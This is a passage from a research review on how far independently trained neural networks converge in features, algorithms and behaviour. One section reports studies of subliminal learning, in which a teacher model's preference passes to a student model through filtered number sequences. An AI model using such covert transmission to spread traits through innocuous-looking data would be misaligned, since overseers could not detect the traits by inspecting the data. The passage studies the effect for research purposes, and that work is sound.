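Here $m$ runs over the other four copies, $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 counts as universal if the baseline is 0.25 but not if it is 0.35.

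Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, just over 1%, passed the threshold. The share was about the same in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would admit more neurons. Even so, the share is surprisingly low for networks with the same objective, data and architecture.

The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to one particular word, to words that begin with a certain letter, or to whatever follows a comma. Others respond to medical text or places in Canada. In later layers, some raise the probability of a whole class of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Most universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one thing.

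Universal neurons also seem to matter for the networks' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that disabling these neurons significantly increased the loss. The neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages of training.

### What superposition can hide

Networks with few matching neurons may still share many features. According to a widely held view, a network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron is used for several features. If two neurons in different networks each add up ten independent, equally strong features and have only one of those features in common, the correlation between them is 0.1. Two networks could therefore have the same features without any matching neurons.

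Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used superposition to explain how neuron matching changes with size. They paired models of similar size from different families, with up to 30 billion weights for language models and 5 billion for vision models. They then counted the pairs of neurons that were each other's single best match. The number of matches $R$ grew with the number of neurons $x$ according to a power law:

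$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Larger networks are therefore more alike at this level when measured by the number of matches, but less alike when measured by the share of neurons that match. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not show the same growth with size, which suggests that the growth in trained networks doesn't come merely from having more candidates.

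Dravid and colleagues propose that a network's most useful features get their own neurons, and that these are the neurons that match across networks. As a network grows, more features get their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster. If so, the matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow, while the others should still respond to a mix of features. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in language and vision models.

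This supports their explanation, but the share of matched neurons could also fall because larger networks learn more features that other networks lack. Counting matched neurons doesn't show whether superposition is hiding shared features or the networks learned different ones.

### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders should help, because they are designed to separate features that share neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoders trained on different language models. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens,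 and cases where several features had the same partner.

Two scores measure how similarly the paired features are arranged in the two models' activation spaces. For middle layers of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, a score based on canonical correlation analysis was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored about 0.0004. Since canonical correlation analysis ignores stretching and RSA doesn't, the scores suggest that the features occupy related spaces but lie at rather different distances from each other in the two models.

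The filters usually kept only about 20% of the pairs, so these scores describe the best-matching part of the dictionaries. The models in each pair also split text into tokens in the same way, and the main comparisons were between models from the same developer. These conditions favour finding shared features.

The remaining 80% of features are not necessarily peculiar to one model, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' random seeds. Each autoencoder had 32,768 dictionary entries, and each entry had one vector for detecting the feature and another for rebuilding the activations from it.

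Paulo and Belrose paired the autoencoders' entries one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the detecting vectors and once using the rebuilding vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The autoencoders shared only 42% of their entries, and larger autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight.

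Many of the unmatched entries have clear meanings. One, for example, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responds to short fragments inside longer, often foreign, words.

This experiment used only one network, so every mismatch must have come from the autoencoders. When two networks appear to share few features, the autoencoders may therefore account for some of the disagreement. A fair study would apply the same matching rule to two autoencoders trained on one network and treat the result as a ceiling. The 42% can't serve as a ceiling for Lan and colleagues' results, because they matched features by activations rather than by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is meaningless between two networks whose vectors lie in different spaces.

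The researcher's choices also affect the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added dictionary entries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise total activation were more consistent than those that allow a fixed number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses. A match between networks is better evidence than a mismatch, but it may partly reflect patterns in the text that both autoencoders processed.

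Researchers can avoid some of this instability by training the two dictionaries together. Dhimoila and colleagues added penalties for disagreement between the dictionaries and found that only 1% of the inputs needed to be paired. With no pairs, the method failed to match individual inputs in real models. To test whether people recognised the shared features, they showed participants the images that most strongly activated one entry and asked which of two other sets belonged to its partner in a different model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-matched entries as for entries from dictionaries trained without the penalties. The method can therefore find shared features that make sense to people. However, because the training rewards agreement, it doesn't show that researchers would find the same features if they analysed the two networks separately.

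### Clocks and pizzas

Comparing algorithms is harder than comparing features, so researchers have mostly used tasks small enough to work out completely. A common choice is modular addition, which means adding two numbers $a$ and $b$, dividing the sum by a fixed number $n$, and taking the remainder. Clock arithmetic is the case $n = 12$, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $n = 59$. Many of the networks placed the numbers around one or more circles, with number $a$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a / n$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that start from such a circle.

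An earlier study by Nanda and colleagues had found the first, the clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. To do so, the network has to multiply coordinates, as in

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest for the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the point midway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. Doubling this direction gives 120°, the position of 4. The network can do the equivalent of this doubling with absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily, while the clock algorithm relies on the attention layer to multiply. The pizza score has an extra factor:

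$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

This factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the algorithm can't determine their sum. With $n = 59$ no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

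Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting from 0, which makes attention constant, to 1, which leaves it fully learned. Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low settings and the clock algorithm at high ones, and wider networks switched at a higher setting. All the networks in this comparison had the same task and loss and reached perfect accuracy, so the objective and the data did not determine which of the two algorithms a network learned.

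Some networks also fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left identifying those networks' algorithms for future work.

### Different seeds, different matrices

Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining any two members of a set into a third. Another example is carrying out two rearrangements of five objects in a row, which amounts to one of the 120 possible rearrangements. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups and proposed that they all use one algorithm:

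1. Replace $a$ and $b$ with matrices, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members of the group.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for $c$ and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when $c$ is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to the clock algorithm.

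Most groups have several suitable families of matrices. Across 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, with only the seed changing, networks used different families and different numbers of them. Two families were most common, but some runs used more. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality, meaning that networks follow the same general principles. The results count against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every run.

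*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) challenged even the weak version. It examined networks trained on rearrangements and concluded that they work with cosets instead of multiplying matrices. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. If different neurons identify different cosets that contain the answer, the answer is the only rearrangement in all of them. Both teams supported their accounts by intervening inside the networks and checking the effects. Deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm requires knowing what each one does, and researchers can disagree about that even for very small networks.

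### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm, and that coset circuits fit the same pattern. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

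Exact cosets don't help with $n = 59$, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle. Circles with different frequencies put different numbers close together, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The researchers proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to clearly separate the correct answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The number of frequencies in trained clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks followed this pattern. The researchers could also replace the neurons in many networks with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy.

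Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the numbers are an exception to the logarithmic pattern. They learn about $n/2$ frequencies instead of a few. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and say that these networks might be learning something significantly different that everyone has missed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as midpoints would, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first, produced the surface of a doughnut, which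 took four directions to describe.

This weakens the case for two separate algorithms, but the outputs of clocks and pizzas can still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a network's score for the correct answer varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in their main pizza example and 0.85 in their main clock example, so distance explained most of the variation in the pizza and little in the clock. Even when networks share a disc at one layer, their later layers may use it differently.

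Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, and that depends on what we want to predict. McCracken and colleagues' description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger $n$. To predict which sums a network will answer with the least confidence, we also need to know whether its scores follow the pizza pattern, in which pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circles get weaker scores. To predict the effect of removing a particular circle, we need to know the network's actual frequencies.

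A description can also be too general for a match between two networks to mean much. "It computes $a + b$ modulo 59" is true of every perfectly accurate network, including one that has memorised all 3,481 sums. McCracken and colleagues' account is more informative because it rules out memorisation and predicts how the number of frequencies grows. It is also the most detailed description here that the task alone nearly determines. Whether a network used the clock or pizza algorithm varied with attention and width, and in the group experiments even a new seed could change which matrices a network used.

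## What differences remain between networks that perform equally well?

Networks that add perfectly modulo 59 can use different frequencies and, on some accounts, different algorithms. Equally accurate networks trained on less artificial tasks also differ internally, and some of these differences affect what happens when someone changes a weight, supplies an unusual input or continues the training.

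### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the full picture shows the network's complete behaviour. One can also draw each hidden neuron's activations across the pixels as a picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourites from a set of 15 pictures and an evolutionary algorithm altered and recombined the networks that generated those favourites. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent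 to train it to reproduce the picture. The two versions had the same architecture and output, and differed only in how their weights were found.

The evolved and trained networks produce skull images that look identical. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network doesn't represent the two sides as symmetric in any layer before the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, while changing a weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

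Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle a regularity, such as symmetry, that a single mechanism could handle, and entangled because things that should vary independently interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.

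Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly, but with its regular features spread over many neurons. They examined the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and moved the weights in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. Networks with only ReLU neurons gave the same result.

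The evolved networks are also not typical solutions, which weakens the comparison. Picbreeder's visitors kept the pictures that they found interesting and that led to further interesting pictures, and this selected strongly for this kind of order. The evolved networks show that a much more regular solution exists and that gradient descent missed it, but gradient descent may not be the cause of the difference. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks than the Picbreeder originals when it had Picbreeder images as explicit targets.

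### Why hidden differences matter in further training

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that these internals affect what a network can learn next. A small example of the idea uses two networks that both compute the absolute value of $x$:

$$A(x) = k\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big), \qquad B(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

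With $k = a = b = 1$, the two networks agree on every input. Suppose these weights are then trained on positive inputs only, with a target slope of 1.2. In network A, $k$ rises to 1.2, so the output at −1 also becomes 1.2. In network B, only $a$ rises, and the output at −1 stays at 1. Comparing the original networks' outputs could not have predicted this difference.

Network B is fractured but not entangled, so changing how it handles positive inputs doesn't affect how it handles negative ones. In networks trained from random weights, the two sides usually share neurons, so a change for positive inputs can disrupt the response to negative ones. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities during new training.

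Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on half of their input range, alternating between a variation of the original pattern and the original, and measured the error on the other half. Hand-built symmetric networks and Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. Training new networks to copy the regular representations also reduced forgetting, which makes it more likely that the representation causes the difference.

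The advantage was limited, because training broke the symmetry of even the hand-built network if the new slope was too far from the old one. There may also be several equally regular solutions. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function looks the same as one tooth of a repeating zigzag, and a network that represents the zigzag would generalise differently.

### Can gradient descent find the regular solution?

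Training can sometimes produce some of the order found in a Picbreeder network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the pattern of connections from one such network, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them. Many hidden neurons became symmetric, though the network was less orderly than the original.

They also found a method that doesn't need the evolved wiring. They trained a fully connected network, found neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activations, deleted one of each pair, retrained, and repeated the process. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were clearly more regular. Deleting as many weights by other methods didn't make the neurons more regular.

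Do and colleagues scored each network by perturbing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while their own method scored above 0 on all three. The score also depended on the number of layers and peaked at a different depth for each picture. A weight that does nothing would also pass, so the score measures robustness as well as order.

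Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training loss instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for activations that the second could reconstruct. The first network drew almost the same butterfly, but its neurons were much more regular. So gradient descent doesn't necessarily produce fractured networks. However, the added loss term acts directly on the network's internals, which would be unnecessary if drawing the right picture were enough to determine them.

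### Are large models fractured too?

The evidence for large language models is indirect because nobody has one with known regular internals to use as a comparison. Kumar and colleagues conclude from uneven behaviour that such models use separate mechanisms where one would do. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but could not do the same with words.

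These failures fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a model could have a single mechanism for adding and still pass it the wrong numbers when the sentence is about geese. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage might be hiding the same fractures. The skull example shows that this is possible, so neither success nor failure on such questions can establish whether the hypothesis is true.

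Studies of networks' internals are more useful. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on Othello moves, which tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for particular squares. They also cite similar findings about how language models do arithmetic. Sheppard and colleagues mention an opposing 2026 argument by Nick Cammarata that neural network representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They reply that one can describe a representation accurately without knowing whether it is good.

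Sheppard and colleagues also tested their method on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. Transformers trained on such tasks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In one ordinary run with weight decay, the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the rest. The additional loss term cut the typical delay to about a twelfth. This suggests that regular internals help a transformer generalise, at least on a problem with one exact rule. The experiment didn't measure how regular the internals are in a model trained on ordinary text.

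### Equal test scores, different answers elsewhere

The skull networks agree on every input they can receive, but most networks that perform equally well agree only on inputs like those in their training data, so they can differ more. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers, such as (3, 3), and the task is to output that number. One network could copy the first entry and another the second. Both would be correct on all such pairs, but given (3, −7), the first network would output 3 and the second −7.

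In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained network, and only the random seed differed. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For these pairs, a model had to recognise, for instance, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

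In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language. Image classifiers trained the same way, for instance, varied much more in accuracy on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

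In 2022, Juneja and colleagues showed that BERT classifiers fell into clusters, so the differences between them weren't just noise. Averaging the weights of two classifiers from the same cluster gave another good classifier, but averaging across clusters did not. The clusters also followed different strategies, with one relying mainly on which words the sentences contained, regardless of their order.

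Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many kinds of model, accuracy on a standard image test usually predicts accuracy on a new set of photographs very well. The main exceptions included some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides. Equally accurate networks may therefore diverge widely mainly on inputs that differ from the training data in particular ways. But two networks with equal accuracy on new photographs can still make different mistakes.

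### Inputs that only one network confuses

In the example with pairs of numbers, the first network can't distinguish (3, −7) from (3, 3). Researchers call such an input a model metamer, meaning an artificial input that produces the same activations in a network as a natural one. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated metamers for real networks by adjusting an artificial input until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph or a recording.

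*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to graph networks, summarises the results of the earlier experiments. Those experiments covered more than a dozen vision models, tested with 16 categories of object, and two hearing models, tested with 793 words. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people identified them hardly better than by guessing.

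Other networks usually couldn't recognise them either. Josh McDermott, one of the researchers, told MIT News that each model seems to have its own "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning changes to the input that leave its activations the same but would alter another model's.

This is compatible with high similarity scores, because those scores come from natural inputs. When the inputs are pairs of equal numbers, the two copying networks have identical kernels, so they would score perfectly on CKA, mKNN and every other common similarity measure. Two vision models could likewise represent the same relationships among all photographs and still respond to different properties of the photographs.

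*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) suggests that metamers may overstate how much networks differ in what they ignore. It used a gradient-free method to search for images that a network responds to in the same way as to an original photograph. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original. Metamers prove that each network has its own blind spots, but the search method strongly affects which ones researchers find.

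Training can also reduce the problem. Of several remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training (which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes) made metamers the most recognisable, but it didn't close the gap with human perception. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes the peculiarities to the training data and the architecture, and reports that Feather and colleagues thought them entirely avoidable.

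### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Networks can also differ in what they learn from another model's output, depending on their starting weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a second model on the result. The second model also came to name cats as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when the second model started from the same weights as the first.

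They explained this mathematically. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L$ a loss that is low when a model has the trait.

1. The teacher takes a small training step that lowers $L$. Its weights become $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$ and $\varepsilon$ is small.
2. On any input, however unrelated to the trait, the teacher's outputs change by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. Here $J$ is the table of slopes that says how each output depends on each weight.
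3. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If it minimises squared error, its step is proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta$.
4. The inner product of the student's step with $\Delta$ is therefore proportional to $\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. The step lowers $L$ as well, unless $J\Delta$ is zero.

If the student starts from different weights from its teacher's, it has a different table of slopes, and the inner product can be negative. Cloud and colleagues showed that the initial weights matter using small classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to match only some extra outputs of its teacher that had nothing to do with digits. The student still scored over 50% on real digits, but the effect disappeared when its initial weights differed from the teacher's.

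The argument covers one small step and guarantees only its direction, so the effect could be tiny. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in open language models depends heavily on the training procedure. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

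It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves among students of a teacher with a preference for wolves, all trained at rank 8. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
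| Qwen's default prompt | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| No prompt | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

In each column, the figure is highest when the prompts match. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to how the model processes single words in the prompt, such as "Qwen". They see subliminal learning as a fragile accident of particular settings.

That explanation seems right for the open models, but it may not cover every case. The digit classifiers didn't use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI doesn't publish. Where the effect does occur, it reveals a difference that ordinary tests would miss. Two models could be equally good at continuing number sequences, yet training on the same sequences would make only one of them state a preference for cats, because the connection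 between numbers and animals depends on the details of each model's weights.

### Similar representations, different reasoning?

Usama and Chang compared 14 language models to see whether models with similar representations reason alike. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They concluded that language models take in a problem in similar ways but work on it differently.

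The figures don't quite support that conclusion. Usama and Chang measured activations at the last word or symbol of the problem, before the model had written anything, so they didn't compare the steps of any written solution. Late layers also prepare the output, which differs between models with different vocabularies. Even two models with identical output probabilities can have a low CKA in the last layer, because the theorem on linear identifiability allows any invertible linear map between their representations. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

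Another of their tests examined whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct did the same for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 5.5% of answers on problems that most of the models had solved. But those directions may just reflect how difficult a problem looks, and a model doesn't need that information to find the answer.

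A simpler result is more convincing evidence that models can have highly similar representations and still disagree about an answer. When two models gave different answers to a problem, their representations were on average slightly more similar (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain how this is possible. Language models' representations were most similar for natural sentences and less similar for text without normal word meanings or sentence structure. They were still substantially similar for lists of made-up words, so some of the similarity can't come from a shared understanding of the text. The representations also matched more closely in broad geometry than in the relative distances among close neighbours, so the models may treat fine distinctions differently.

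### Do the differences shrink with scale?

The clearest evidence that these differences shrink with scale comes from models' outputs. Larger Pythia models recovered more quickly from the phase of training in which models with different seeds diverge, except on rare words. The disappearance of GPT-3's counting error in GPT-4 also fits, but it isn't firm evidence about the models' internals.

When Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion weights to their comparison of reasoning, the gap in CKA between hard and easy problems hardly changed, at 0.062 compared with 0.067. This check doesn't cover the drop between early and late layers, which is more closely related to reasoning. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models may be more alike in mathematics because few methods work there. If so, the type of problem would matter as well as model size.

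Metamers and subliminal learning provide even less evidence about whether differences shrink as models grow. Changing the training did the most to make metamers recognisable, and it isn't clear what size alone would do. Subliminal learning occurs in models as large as GPT-4.1 but not in the much smaller Llama 3.1 model that Nief and colleagues tested, so it doesn't simply weaken with size.

Do and colleagues argue that scale makes the problem of fractured representations worse. They reason that as a network gets wider, the number of ways to fit the data grows much faster than the number of regular ways, so regular solutions become a vanishing share of the total. But training doesn't pick solutions at random, and they also argue that gradient descent favours regular ones to some extent.

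Kumar and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and checking whether symmetry eventually appears inside it. More examples might force the network to represent what all skulls have in common, or might just produce more fragments. Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures at once, and the regular structure disappeared. But three pictures are very few, and a network that draws thousands of skulls would benefit much more from representing symmetry only once.

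## Does convergence justify explaining a network by its objective alone?

Networks that perform equally well can differ in their features, their algorithms and their answers to unusual inputs. These differences don't by themselves refute the view that the training objective explains what networks learn, because a good explanation can leave out a great deal. Philosophers of biology have examined closely when such omissions are justified.

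### Explaining an outcome without its history

Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, gives the example of a cup of coffee at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. It is often better to explain its temperature by saying that it has been in a 70-degree office for hours than by describing how hot it was four hours ago and how quickly it lost heat through evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. The shorter explanation also makes clear that cold tea would have reached the same temperature.

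Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, distinguished explanations of this kind from causal ones. A causal explanation gives the actual history of an event, while an equilibrium explanation shows that any of a range of histories would have led to it. A standard example is Ronald Fisher's account from 1930 of why so many species have about equal numbers of males and females:

1. Suppose males are rarer than females. The average male then has more offspring than the average female.
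2. Parents who produce more sons therefore tend to have more grandchildren.
3. If offspring inherit the tendency to produce sons, males become more common.
4. The advantage disappears once the sexes are equally common. The same reasoning applies in reverse if females are rarer.

Fisher assumed that sons and daughters cost their parents the same. If a son costs $C_1$ and a daughter $C_2$, the share of sons at equilibrium is

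$$r = \frac{C_2}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, a third of offspring would be male. The formula for this ratio does not include the population's starting ratio.

*Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice, 2013) argues that optimality models often explain better because they omit the actual causes. An explanation based on one population's history wouldn't apply to another that faced the same trade-off but had a different past. Others think the models are still causal. *Optimality Explanations* describes the view that they are "censored" causal explanations, which deliberately leave out some causes to focus on others. Potochnik counts them as broadly causal, since heating the office would change the temperature of the coffee. This dispute matters little for neural networks, because on either view the explanation works only if the outcome doesn't depend much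 on the path taken to reach it.

The strongest case for explaining networks by their objective treats the learned representation as an equilibrium that training reaches from many starting points and by many paths. Random seeds vary the starting point, while architectures and optimisers vary the path. If nearly all of them lead to the same representation, a step-by-step history of one training run would add little to the explanation, and so might a detailed study of one network's weights. Convergence between networks is the right kind of evidence for such an equilibrium.

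### Tasks as constraints

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, apply this reasoning to brains and the networks that model them. They picture all possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape, where height represents performance on the task. If the landscape has only one peak, every successful system had to end up near it, but if it has many distant peaks, which one a system reached is mostly an accident of history.

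Cao and Yamins's main evidence comes from convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After a linear fit, the networks' activations predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, even though the networks themselves weren't trained on brain data. Untrained networks, shallower networks and mismatched layers of the trained networks predicted the responses less well. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be close to a miracle if the task and the architecture didn't constrain the brain and the networks in similar ways.

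The evidence is impressive, but it doesn't support explaining a network by its objective alone. An ideal observer, a model with perfect knowledge of each object's category, meets the goal perfectly but predicted the neurons less well than the networks did. Cao and Yamins attribute this to the networks having to work out the category from the image, as the brain does. They describe network models in terms of an architecture, an objective and a learning rule, and say that the goal determines the landscape only after one has chosen a type of architecture. They also accept that their approach explains nothing when the outcome is a historical accident.

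Rice adds that to explain an outcome as the best one available, a model must correctly describe the constraints, the trade-offs and why the system would reach the optimum. For example, the biologist G. A. Parker calculated that male dung flies would fertilise eggs at the highest rate if they mated for 41 minutes at a time. The observed average was 36 minutes. Parker's calculation explains this only if natural selection favours a higher rate of fertilisation and if chance and genetic limits don't interfere much.

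The corresponding assumption for a network is that training reaches a minimum of the loss and, if there are several, a particular one. The objective alone can't guarantee this, because it also depends on the training procedure. In the experiments with linear autoencoders, nearly all pairs of runs trained with weight decay and enough data agreed on distances, while no pairs trained with plain gradient descent did.

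A defender could make a weaker claim. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes two uses of optimality models. In the strong use, a biologist claims that natural selection is the only important influence on a trait. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes selection's influence, and Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend more than this. Similarly, a defender could say that the objective pushes representations in a certain direction without denying that other factors matter. That is much easier to defend, but it means giving up the hope of explaining a network without looking inside it.

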